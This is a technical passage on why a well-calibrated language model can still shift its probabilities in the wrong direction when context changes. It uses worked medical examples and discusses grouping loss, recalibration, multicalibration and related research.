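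The reversal cannot happen if the proportion of men is the same among treated and untreated patients, which random assignment roughly ensures in a large trial. Ordinary contexts don't guarantee this balance, so anyone testing a model has to specify what else the context contained. If the prompt mentions the patient's sex, adding the treatment should produce a positive shift, and a tester who used the pooled figures would wrongly expect none. These shifts concern only prediction. Whether a doctor should give the treatment is a causal question, which the pooled figures do not settle.

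Context can also change what the question means. In "Will it be hot tomorrow?", "hot" means a different temperature in Helsinki than in Dubai. If a model's probability of "yes" changes when the prompt names the city, some of the change reflects the weather and some reflects the meaning of "hot", so it is not a shift in belief about a single event. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found a strong effect of this type. A model had to turn vague words such as "slightly" into numerical changes to an allocation. When the prompt stated the current allocation, grouping the model's responses by that figure accounted for roughly ten times as much of their variation in rank as grouping them by the word. Defining the event in advance avoids the problem, for example by asking whether the airport thermometer will pass 30 degrees.

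The true shift can also be zero, either because the context is irrelevant, because it repeats something already known, or because its effects cancel, as in Simpson's pooled figures. A measured model shift is almost never exactly zero, however, so a strict comparison of signs would mark nearly every response in these cases wrong. Testers need to choose a tolerance beforehand. Jhang, for instance, set five percentage points as the smallest movement of interest before the main runs. It makes sense to leave cases with no true shift out of directional agreement and measure how much the model moved, for which unsigned scores are well suited.

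### Where the probabilities come from

All of this assumes we can measure the model's answer distribution. The three common ways to measure it can give different shifts.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or token. They are precise enough to reveal tiny shifts, but they apply to particular strings of text, so "rain" and "it will rain" each get their own probability. Repeated sampling avoids this problem by asking the question many times and counting the answers, but it adds noise. With 100 samples before the context and 100 after, and probabilities near one half, the measured difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real rise of 5 points would look like a fall about a quarter of the time. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, but models tend to give round and rather high numbers, which can hide a small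 shift or leave no room for an upward one.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the method matters. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, having each model give an answer and state its confidence. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. One version used the bare question, and another used the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

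With the bare question, the expected calibration errors of stated confidence and token probability differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the text before the answer moved this gap by an average of 0.287, and in eight of the 20 combinations the change reversed which of the two looked better calibrated. The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so models that had seemed underconfident in 18 combinations seemed overconfident in all 20. The change affected more than the scale of the scores, because the gap in AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank, also moved by 0.189, compared with an original gap of 0.145.

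Part of the rise is expected because a model usually gives a higher probability to its own wording in the place where it produced it. But the facts about each question had not changed, so a tester who compared the bare question with the longer prompt would have recorded an enormous model shift with no evidence behind it. Most of the change in the gap came from the wording of the instruction, and very little came from where the answer began. When Kim and Kang started instead from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, the gap in calibration error moved by 0.113. To measure a model shift, a tester should change only the context and keep the instruction, the answer format and the method of reading probabilities the same. The result will still include the effect of having more text in the prompt, which the tester can estimate by adding an irrelevant passage of similar length.

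## Why a calibrated model can ignore or reverse the direction

The differences between a model's probabilities can be wrong even when the probabilities match the observed frequencies, for the following reasons.

1. Calibration compares each prediction with the average outcome of all the cases that received it.
2. Cases that received the same prediction can have different true probabilities.
3. When the context of a question changes, the question moves from one group of cases to another. The averages of the two groups can differ in one direction while the question's own true probability moves in the other.

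Calibration therefore leaves open what happens to any single question when its context changes.

### Two constructed examples

The numbers in both examples are invented, and all cases count equally.

In the first example, half the patients who take a test get a positive result. The disease is present in 80% of patients who test positive and 20% of those who test negative. A model gives every patient the base rate, 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated. Changing "negative" to "positive" in the prompt should raise the probability by 60 percentage points, but the model's answer stays at 0.5. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same construction with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

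In the second example, the model does respond to the test. Patients come from either a low-risk or a high-risk group, and the prompt contains either a positive test result or none.

| Case | True probability of disease | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no test | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Low risk, positive test | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| High risk, no test | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High risk, positive test | 0.8 | 0.5 |

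A positive result has the same likelihood ratio, about 2.7, in both groups and raises the true probability by 20 points in each. The model's probability falls by 10 points in both groups, so its directional agreement is zero.

Yet the model is perfectly calibrated. It assigns 0.4 only to low-risk patients with a positive test, 40% of whom are ill, and 0.6 only to high-risk patients with no test, 60% of whom are ill. It assigns 0.5 to two groups of patients. In one group 20% are ill and in the other 80% are, which averages 50%.

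The model also has a better Brier score than a model that always outputs 0.5. Its expected scores in the four cases are 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.25, which average 0.245, while the constant model scores 0.25. Anyone choosing between the two by calibration and Brier score would pick the model that misreads every positive test.

### How differences between questions hide reversed shifts

Let $P$ be the true probability in a case and $q$ the model's probability. Calibration means that among cases with the same $q$, the average of $P$ is $q$, or $E[P \mid q] = q$. It follows that $E[P] = E[q]$ and that $E[Pq] = E\big[q\,E[P \mid q]\big] = E[q^2]$. Subtracting the product of the averages from both sides gives

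$$\mathrm{Cov}(P, q) = \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and a variance is never negative. So if a calibrated model's predictions vary at all, they rise and fall with the truth overall. But the overall covariance is a sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P,q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar P, \bar q)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(P, q \mid \text{question})\big]}_{\text{within questions}},$$

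where $\bar P$ and $\bar q$ are a question's averages over its contexts. Only the part within questions depends on what happens when the context changes. With two equally common contexts per question, it is a quarter of the average of $\Delta_{\text{true}} \times \Delta_{\text{model}}$, so it is negative if reversed shifts outweigh correct ones.

In the second example, each risk group counts as a question. The average true probability is 0.3 for low-risk patients and 0.7 for high-risk patients, and the model's averages are 0.45 and 0.55. The covariance between questions is therefore $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.010$. Within each question, the true shift is +0.2 and the model shift is −0.1, which gives a covariance of −0.005. The total is 0.005, which equals the variance of the predictions, as calibration requires. The total is positive because the model gives high-risk patients somewhat higher probabilities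 on average, and this outweighs its shift in the wrong direction on the test.

Calibration fixes only the sum of the between-question and within-question parts. If every question had the same average true probability, the between-question part would be zero and shifts could not be reversed on average. With one question and two contexts, a calibrated model whose prediction changes between the contexts must shift it by exactly the right amount, because each prediction then occurs in only one context. The more the questions differ, the more room there is for reversed shifts, and tests of language models usually mix many kinds of question.

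Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, reach a similar result for a model's confidence that it will answer correctly. They show the model the same problem with different amounts and kinds of evidence, and ask whether its confidence changes as much as its success rate does. Their proof splits the squared error into an error in each problem's average and an error in the changes from one set of evidence to another. With two contexts per question, it becomes

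$$E\big[(q-P)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar q - \bar P)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\,E\big[(\Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{true}})^2\big].$$

Calibration does not constrain the last term. A model that always gave each problem's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated without ever responding to evidence. In the example of the two risk groups, the total squared error is 0.045, and each term contributes half of it.

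### Grouping loss

When a model is calibrated, all of this squared error is grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same prediction. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits the term to Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, and notes that Murphy and Winkler recognized in 1977 that perfectly calibrated predictions can still have this error. Tasche suggests calling it "information gap loss", because it comes from available information that the prediction did not use.

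If $C$ is the observed frequency among all cases that received the same prediction, the expected Brier score is

$$E\big[(q-Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(q-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[(C-P)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[P(1-P)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} .$$

In the second example, the patients who received 0.4 or 0.6 add nothing to the grouping loss. The other half received 0.5, and their true probabilities differ from that by 0.3, so the grouping loss is $0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$. The calibration loss is zero and the irreducible part is 0.20, so the three add up to the score of 0.245. In the first example, the grouping loss is 0.09.

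If a model has no calibration loss and no grouping loss, its probabilities are the true ones and all its shifts are correct. But a model can have grouping loss and still shift its answers correctly. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to every patient without a test and 0.6 to every patient with a positive one, regardless of risk group. It is calibrated and has a grouping loss of 0.04, yet its shift of +0.2 is right for both groups.

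Grouping loss is hard to measure because it depends on the true probability of each case, and most real cases have only one outcome. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower bound. They take cases that received about the same confidence and look for regions where the outcomes differ. Suppose a network is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 0.7, but those cases split into two equal regions where it is right 60% and 80% of the time. The grouping loss among those cases is then at least 0.01. They use a decision tree to search for such regions in the network's internal representations of the cases. They train the tree on one half of the data and measure the frequencies on the other half, because some of the differences a tree finds in its training data are due to chance. They also correct for random variation in small regions and for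 bins that combine cases with different confidence.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers and found little or no grouping loss on photographs like those in the training data. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, and recalibration did not remove it. Similarly, the language model BART, fine-tuned on questions about five topics, had no detectable grouping loss on those topics but did have it on five new ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports substantial grouping loss in the confidence scores of more recent language models, both between groups that the researchers chose in advance and between groups that a decision tree found.

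These studies show that good average calibration can hide large differences between cases, a condition necessary for reversed shifts. None of them changed a context and measured the resulting shift.

### What grouping loss costs a decision maker

Suppose a doctor relies on the model in the second example to treat patients whose probability of disease is at least 0.55. Without a test result, the doctor makes the right decision for both groups. The model gives low-risk patients a probability of 0.5, so they aren't treated, and high-risk patients 0.6, so they are. After a positive test, the model's probability for high-risk patients drops to 0.5, so the doctor no longer treats them, although they now have an 80% chance of being ill. A useful test result has made the doctor's decisions worse, even though the model is calibrated.

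Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out how large such losses can be. They compare the decisions a person would make from calibrated predictions with those the person would make from the true probabilities, and call the difference in expected value the regret. Let $G$ be the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction, and let $U$ be the cost of a false alarm plus the cost of a miss. If the calibrated prediction falls exactly on the decision threshold, then

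$$U\,G \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,U\sqrt{G}.$$

For the patients who received 0.5, $G$ is 0.09. If the threshold is also 0.5 and each kind of error has a loss of 1, the regret must lie between 0.18 and 0.30. It is 0.30, because the doctor is wrong 50% of the time with the model's prediction and would be wrong 20% of the time with the true probabilities. Grouping loss matters less when predictions are far from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would cause no regret here, since all four true probabilities and all the model's predictions are above 0.1.

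The same researchers tested six pretrained models on 14 sets of text labelled for hate speech, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. More elaborate recalibration methods improved decisions no more than isotonic regression, a simple method that replaces scores with the best-fitting frequencies that never decrease as the score rises. Methods that used the text itself, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer, improved decisions more. The estimated regret from grouping loss explained about half the variation in this extra improvement, while calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC each explained a tenth or less. A moderator could therefore have learned little from a low calibration error about how much better the decisions could be.

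### Correct directions with poor calibration

A model's answers can also move in the right direction while being badly calibrated. The table compares several forecasters on the four kinds of patient in the second example. Each arrow runs from no test to a positive test.

| Forecaster | Low risk | High risk | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0 | 0.200 | 2 of 2 |
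| Misreads the test, calibrated | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 of 2 |
| Far too high | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.369 | 2 of 2 |
| Ignores risk group | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 2 of 2 |
| Knows risk group, slightly misreads the test | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.110 | 0.212 | 0 of 2 |

The forecaster whose probabilities are far too high has by far the worst calibration error and Brier score, but it always raises its probability after a positive test and ranks the four kinds of patient correctly. Recalibration could therefore correct its probabilities completely, by changing 0.80 to 0.20, 0.85 to 0.40, and so on. Recalibration would not change the calibrated forecaster that misreads the test, because each of its predictions already matches the observed frequency.

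### Why recalibration cannot turn a shift around

Most recalibration methods for yes/no questions apply an increasing function $f$ to the model's probability. If $f$ is strictly increasing and $q' > q$, then $f(q') > f(q)$. Recalibration therefore doesn't change whether a probability rises or falls when the context changes, so directional agreement stays the same, although the size of the shifts can change a lot. Temperature scaling works this way, and so does Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, as long as the curve slopes upward.

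Whether recalibration can change the direction of a shift depends on the method. Isotonic regression can produce a function with flat stretches, so it can erase a small shift but cannot reverse one. A method that allows decreasing functions can reverse every shift, which would help a forecaster who was consistently backwards. A method that uses a different function for each context, or that uses the question as well as the probability, can also change directions, but it adds information that the original probability did not contain.

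The argument also fails with three or more answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, which we can treat as one question before and after a change of context. The model's raw scores for answers A, B and C are −2, −3 and −3 before the change and 0, −0.1 and −3 after it. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A falls from 0.576 to 0.512. At a temperature of 3, it rises from 0.411 to 0.428. The odds between any two answers still move in the same direction at both temperatures, because temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant.

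In experiments on language models, recalibration has improved calibration without changing how the models rank cases. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that screen harmful content, the general-purpose models were so overconfident that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling improved their calibration but left the rates of false alarms and misses unchanged. Li and colleagues found the same limit when they gave the model Kimi K2.6 varying amounts of evidence about real emergency patients with abdominal disease. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of the model's confidence from 0.219 to 0.124 but left its AUROC at 0.686. Training the model's confidence to match its success rate with different sets of evidence raised the AUROC to 0.844 and lowered the Brier score to 0.105. AUROC compares cases from different patients as well as from the same patient, so the improvement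 does not all come from better responses to new evidence.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how recalibration affects direction when language models grade other models' answers. Direction there means which of two responses to the same prompt is better, but the mathematics is the same as for context, with prompts in place of questions and responses in place of contexts. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores. Leaving out ties, the two agreed on the better response in 66.3% of pairs before recalibration and 66.5% after isotonic regression. The figure can change slightly because isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which are then left out of the count. A recalibration that also used other features of the response changed some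 directions for the worse, lowering agreement to 58.8%.

The scores also show how differences between prompts can make a judge look better than it is. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and often gave two responses the same one. When Landesberg asked it directly which response was better, it picked the right one in 78.5% of the pairs where its scores had tied but the reference scores had not. GPT-5 could often tell apart responses it had scored the same, but no recalibration of those scores could have recovered the difference.

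### Objections

*Beyond Calibration*, by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, collects passages from textbooks and other well-regarded works that treat a calibrated probability as the true probability of the individual case. Under that definition, the model in the second example is not calibrated, since it gives 0.5 to low-risk patients of whom only 20% are ill. A model that met the definition would always move its answers in the correct direction, because every probability it gave would be correct. But expected calibration error and reliability diagrams do not test for this stronger property, so a good result on them is no evidence that a model has it.

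The objection is right that the ordinary definition of calibration has a weakness. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. The two errors can cancel, leaving the model perfectly calibrated overall. In the medical example, checking calibration separately for each risk group, or for patients with and without a test, would reveal the model's errors. How much these checks help depends on which groups one chooses.

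A proper scoring rule may not expose the reversed model either. No forecaster can beat the true probabilities, which score 0.200 in the table, but when we compare imperfect models, the one with the better score can have the worse directions. The forecaster that ignores the risk group uses the test perfectly and scores 0.240. The one that uses the risk group but makes slight errors about the test gets a better score, 0.212, although both its shifts are in the wrong direction. Identifying the high-risk patients improves its score more than its errors about the test worsen it.

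A Brier score close enough to the best possible one would rule out large reversals. By the formula for two contexts, a shift that is absent or reversed adds at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\Delta_{\text{true}}^2$ to a question's average score. For a true shift of 20 points, this minimum increase is 0.01, so a forecaster in the table with a score below 0.21 must get at least one direction right. For a true shift of 5 points, it is only about 0.0006, which would be very hard to notice. We also rarely know the best possible score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from perfect probabilities for unpredictable events or from poor probabilities for predictable ones.

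## Whether calibration within groups and contexts closes the gap

A calibrated model can respond wrongly to every test result because calibration averages over all cases with the same forecast, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A possible remedy is to require calibration within smaller groups, where fewer errors can cancel. Computer scientists call this multicalibration.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a form of discrimination. Suppose a lender's algorithm gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The forecasts are calibrated for the community, but they hurt the members who would probably repay. If the lender's data can identify those members, requiring calibration within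 that smaller group prevents the algorithm from giving them all the community's average.

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of groups that someone has chosen to check. A model is multicalibrated on $\mathcal{C}$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid q = v,\ \text{case in } S) - v\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every forecast } v.$$

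The full definition also allows the model to be miscalibrated on a small fraction of each group, because some forecasts are too rare within a group to check. Groups can overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, people over 60 and women over 60. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everyone.

### Finding and correcting the errors

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts from any set of forecasts, such as 0.5 for everyone, and divides each group into slices of cases with similar forecasts. If the average outcome in a slice differs from the average forecast by more than the tolerance, the algorithm adds the difference to every forecast in the slice. A correction can push overlapping slices outside the tolerance, so the algorithm repeats the search until every slice is within it.

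It always stops, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. If a slice contains a share $w$ of all cases and its forecasts are too low by $\delta$ on average, correcting it lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by

$$w\,E\big[(P-q)^2 - (P-q-\delta)^2\big] = w\,(2\delta^2 - \delta^2) = w\,\delta^2 .$$

If every forecast starts at 0.5, that distance is at most 1/4 at the start, and it can't fall below zero. The algorithm therefore makes at most 10,000 corrections if each slice holds at least 1% of the cases and the tolerance is 0.05. This bound assumes exact averages. In practice the algorithm estimates them from data, and because it reuses the same data, it needs safeguards against fitting noise.

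The earlier model, which lowered its forecast after a positive test in both risk groups, can be corrected if the algorithm checks patients with and without a test separately. Patients without a test who received a forecast of 0.5 are ill 20% of the time, so the algorithm changes their forecast to 0.2. Patients with a positive test who received 0.5 are ill 80% of the time, so their forecast becomes 0.8. After these two corrections, all four forecasts are right. The algorithm does not need patients' risk groups as input, because within each context the model's forecasts already differed between the two groups.

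### Calibration within each context

In general, calibration within each context guarantees less than that. Suppose every question appears equally often with context $c$ and with context $c'$. Calibration within a context implies that the average forecast there equals the average true probability. Subtracting the averages for $c$ from those for $c'$ gives

$$E[\Delta_{\text{model}}] = E[\Delta_{\text{true}}].$$

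The average shift across questions is therefore correct. A model that reverses every shift can't pass, since its average shift would have the wrong sign. But a model that passes can still get the direction wrong on a particular question.

| Question | True probability, $c$ → $c'$ | Model's probability, $c$ → $c'$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 |

With context $c$, the model gives 0.4 to both questions, and the true probabilities average 0.4. With $c'$, it gives 0.6 to both, and the true probabilities average 0.6. The model is calibrated within each context, but its probability for B moves in the wrong direction when the context changes.

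A model can even move in the wrong direction on most questions. Suppose there are ten questions, and the context lowers the true probability from 0.50 to 0.45 on nine of them and raises it from 0.05 to 0.95 on the tenth. A model that goes from 0.455 to 0.5 on all ten is calibrated within each context and gets the average shift exactly right, but its directional agreement is only 10%.

The guarantee also depends on having the same mix of questions in each context. Suppose doctors give the test mostly to low-risk patients, who make up 90% of those with a positive result but only 10% of those without a test. With the true probabilities from the medical example (0.2 rising to 0.4 for low-risk patients, and 0.6 rising to 0.8 for high-risk patients), 56% of untested patients are ill and 44% of patients with a positive test are. A model that forecasts 0.56 without a test and 0.44 after a positive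 one is calibrated within both contexts, but its forecast falls when every patient's true probability rises, which is Simpson's paradox again. To rule this out, a tester has to put the same questions into both contexts instead of relying on naturally occurring pairs.

The model must also be able to tell the contexts apart. Suppose the same symptoms mean a 20% chance of disease at one hospital and a 40% chance at another, and the model does not know which hospital a patient is in. It should forecast 40% to minimize the higher of its two expected Brier scores, but that forecast is calibrated only at the second hospital and is 20 points too high at the first. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows more generally that a single predictor with the best possible worst-case score across several populations can still be better calibrated for some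 than for others.

### Calibration within each question

We could instead require calibration within each question, across its contexts. The previous section showed that with two contexts, the model's answer must then shift by exactly the right amount or not at all, so it can't shift in the wrong direction.

With three contexts it can. Suppose they are equally common.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
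|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model is calibrated on this question, because the true probabilities in the two contexts where it assigns 0.4 average 0.4. But going from context 1 to context 3 raises the true probability by 10 percentage points and lowers the model's probability by the same amount.

The covariance argument from the previous section applies to each question separately, which limits how bad the reversals can get. For each question, the product of the true shift and the model shift, averaged over all pairs of contexts, can't be negative. In the table the three products are 0.03, −0.01 and 0. Reversals on large shifts therefore have to be offset by correct shifts elsewhere on the same question. This is a much stronger protection than overall calibration, which would let good forecasts on one question offset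 reversals on another.

A model can also satisfy both requirements while ignoring the context. Suppose the context raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 on one question and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 on another. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated within each question and within each context. The probability depends on the combination of question and context, and neither grouping separates the combinations.

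### Calibration on every full input

The next step is to make every combination of question and context a group of its own. The model gives one forecast per input, so calibration within the group requires

$$q(x, c) = P(Y = 1 \mid x, c).$$

Every forecast is then the true probability and every shift is correct.

Nobody can check this when each input occurs only once, as is usually the case with the long texts given to language models. The observed frequency in a group of one is always 0 or 1, so only a forecaster who correctly predicted every outcome with certainty would pass. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, point out that we can't tell from outcomes alone whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, or lie in between.

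Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that there are no true individual probabilities. Every probability comes from a method that keeps some details of a case and ignores the rest. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, the number presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who sorted patients differently would have given another number. If Höltgen is right, the direction of a true shift can also depend on which details the method keeps, as it depended on whether Simpson's patients were sorted by sex. The results for groups hold either way, because they require only frequencies.

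Researchers can check individual forecasts when they build the correct probabilities into the test. *RevealBelief* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) does this for questions about partly hidden rooms. In each of 4,000 test families, four possible arrangements of a simulated room share the same first image. Each arrangement has a known starting probability, so the researchers can calculate the correct answer probabilities. The mean squared distance from the correct probabilities was 0.0065 for the researchers' method and 0.0113 for a vision-language model trained to answer directly, or typical errors of about 8 and 11 percentage points.

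### How much data the groups need

Between one group and one group per input, the cost depends on the number and the size of the groups. If $\gamma$ is the share of all cases in the smallest group, the number of cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need for their guarantee grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}} .$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of cases required, provided the groups stay as large, because each case counts toward many overlapping groups. Computing time, however, grows a thousandfold. Making the smallest group a tenth as large multiplies the required cases by about 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies them by about 45.

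If a test presents 1,000 questions in each of 50 contexts, checking calibration by question and by context separately involves 1,050 groups, the smallest containing 0.1% of the cases. Checking every combination of question and context involves 50,000 groups, each containing 0.002% of the cases. By the formula, that requires about 550 times as many cases.

Checking calibration takes a fair number of cases, even for one group. If a model's forecasts for a group are too low by 0.2 on average, a bound in Höltgen's paper implies that up to about a tenth of random samples of 200 cases could still show an error below 0.05. With 500 cases, that upper limit drops to 0.4% of samples.

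### Choosing the groups

Nobody can check every group, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest all groups that a simple computation could pick out from the data in advance, such as those defined by any combination of four attributes. They exclude groups that can be identified only afterwards. For example, suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecasts were far too high for the two dry days, but nothing distinguished those days beforehand. Gopalan and Hu add that how rich the collection of groups can be depends on the available data and computing power.

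The most useful groups for checking the direction of a shift separate the questions on which a context counts in favour of an answer from those on which it counts against. In the example with questions A and B, checking each question separately within each context would expose the error on B. A tester who could sort all the questions perfectly would already know the true directions. But human judgements could provide a rough sorting, and calibration within each group and context would then make the average shift in each group correct.

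Höltgen objects that algorithms which adjust to past errors, even when adapted to small patches of the input space, do little better than forecasting each patch's average, and that the choice of patches therefore determines in advance which cases get individual treatment. That is a fair description of a model that meets the requirement just by forecasting those averages. But the algorithm can also start from an existing model that makes fine distinctions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting such a model increases its squared error very little, if at all, and that if the corrections change its forecasts a lot, they make them more accurate.

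We can also think of the choice as a choice of tests. We can make a fake copy of a record of forecasts and outcomes by replacing each outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast. In the fake record, events with a forecast of 0.3 happen 30% of the time by construction. Gopalan and Hu explain that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in both records.

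Dwork and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Choose a set of tests, each of which looks at a case $i$ and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. The model passes with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every test $A$ in the set,

$$\big|\Pr[A(i, Y) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{Y}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome and $\tilde{Y}$ the simulated one. For questions A and B above, a test that returns 1 when the context is $c'$ and the answer is yes does so in 30% of cases in both records. A test that also requires the question to be B returns 1 in 10% of real cases and 15% of simulated ones, and so detects the reversal.

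The information available to the tests also matters. If they use only cases and outcomes, passing them amounts to having the right average forecast in each group. If they also use the forecasts, passing is equivalent to multicalibration. At the next level of access, testers can ask the model for forecasts on cases outside the sample. This matters for shifts because a log of past forecasts usually contains each question in only one context. A tester who can query the model can change the context and measure the model shift directly, but still needs outcomes or a substitute for them to estimate the true shift. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk predictions should have at least this access, and prove, under assumptions about which computations are hard, that it allows much stronger tests.

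A model can pass every feasible test and still give forecasts that differ from the true probabilities. Suppose a context contains the answer to a yes/no question, encrypted in a way that nobody can break. The true probability given that context is 0 or 1, but a model that stays at 0.5 would pass any test that a real tester could run. The model misses a shift of 0.5 in the true probability, though no usable model could have done better.

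### Which conditional predictions are safe

Even a forecast that ignores the context can be good enough for some purposes. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, calls a distribution safe for a prediction task if its predictions do as well, on average, as they would if the distribution were true.

Suppose we know that an event happens 90% of the time, and that some further information $V$ might be related to it in an unknown way. After we learn $V$, the correct probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster who ignores $V$ and keeps saying 0.9 is nevertheless safe in the following sense. For any action $a$ with a loss $L(Y, a)$ that depends only on the action and the outcome,

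$$E_P[L(Y,a)] = E_q[L(Y,a) \mid V = v] \quad \text{for every } v.$$

The left side is the real average loss and the right side is the loss the forecaster expects.

This fails once the stakes depend on $V$. Suppose $V = 1$ in a tenth of cases, and the event never happens in those cases and always happens in the rest. A bet costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. The forecaster expects to gain 10 cents per bet, and does on average if it bets every time. If someone offers the bet only when $V = 1$, the forecaster still expects to gain 10 cents but loses 80 every time.

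Grünwald arranges such guarantees in a hierarchy, with validity at the top and calibration lower down. A forecast is valid if it is the correct conditional probability for every value of the context. He proves that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is correct given some coarser summary of the context. For the base-rate forecaster, that summary contains no information. We can infer the effect of a context from two forecasts only if we know that the summary distinguishes the contexts, and calibration doesn't guarantee that.

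Calibration for an event also doesn't carry over to questions that combine the event with the context. If a source says the event won't happen and the forecaster still gives it a probability of 0.9, the forecast implies a 90% chance that the source is wrong, even though the source might always be right.

Using the context in the wrong way can be unsafe too. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, say door 3. Ruling out door 3 and rescaling the other two probabilities raises the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the host picks at random when he could open either door, the correct probability stays at 1/3, so rescaling shifts the answer when it shouldn't. According to Grünwald, rescaling is safe only if the possible observations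 don't overlap. Here they are "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3", which both include door 1. The same mistake is possible whenever someone who knows more than the forecaster decides which piece of information to pass on.

### When conditional probabilities are calibrated

Höltgen asks when a forecast of "the probability of $A$ given $B$" will match the frequency of $A$ in the cases where $B$ holds. Forecasts for a set of cases are calibrated here if they add up to the number of events that occur in that set.

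Take 1,000 pairs of consecutive days in the town where it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster gives 0.30 to rain on the first day and 0.195 to rain on both. These forecasts are calibrated if it rains on the first day in 300 pairs and on both days in 195. The forecast for the second day, given rain on the first, is then calibrated on those 300 pairs only if it equals 195/300, or 0.65. In general, with $d$ cases, $B$ holds in $d\,p(B)$ of them and $A$ and $B$ both hold in $d\,p(A \cap B)$, so

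$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(A \cap B)}{p(B)} .$$

This is the textbook definition of conditional probability, derived here from calibration. If the forecaster's unconditional probability of 0.30 for the second day is also calibrated, the shift from 0.30 to 0.65 is correct.

The result is weaker when the questions differ. Höltgen's general version lets $A$ and the input vary from case to case but requires the same $p(B)$ throughout, and it determines only the total of the conditional forecasts. Individual forecasts can be too high or too low as long as the errors cancel.

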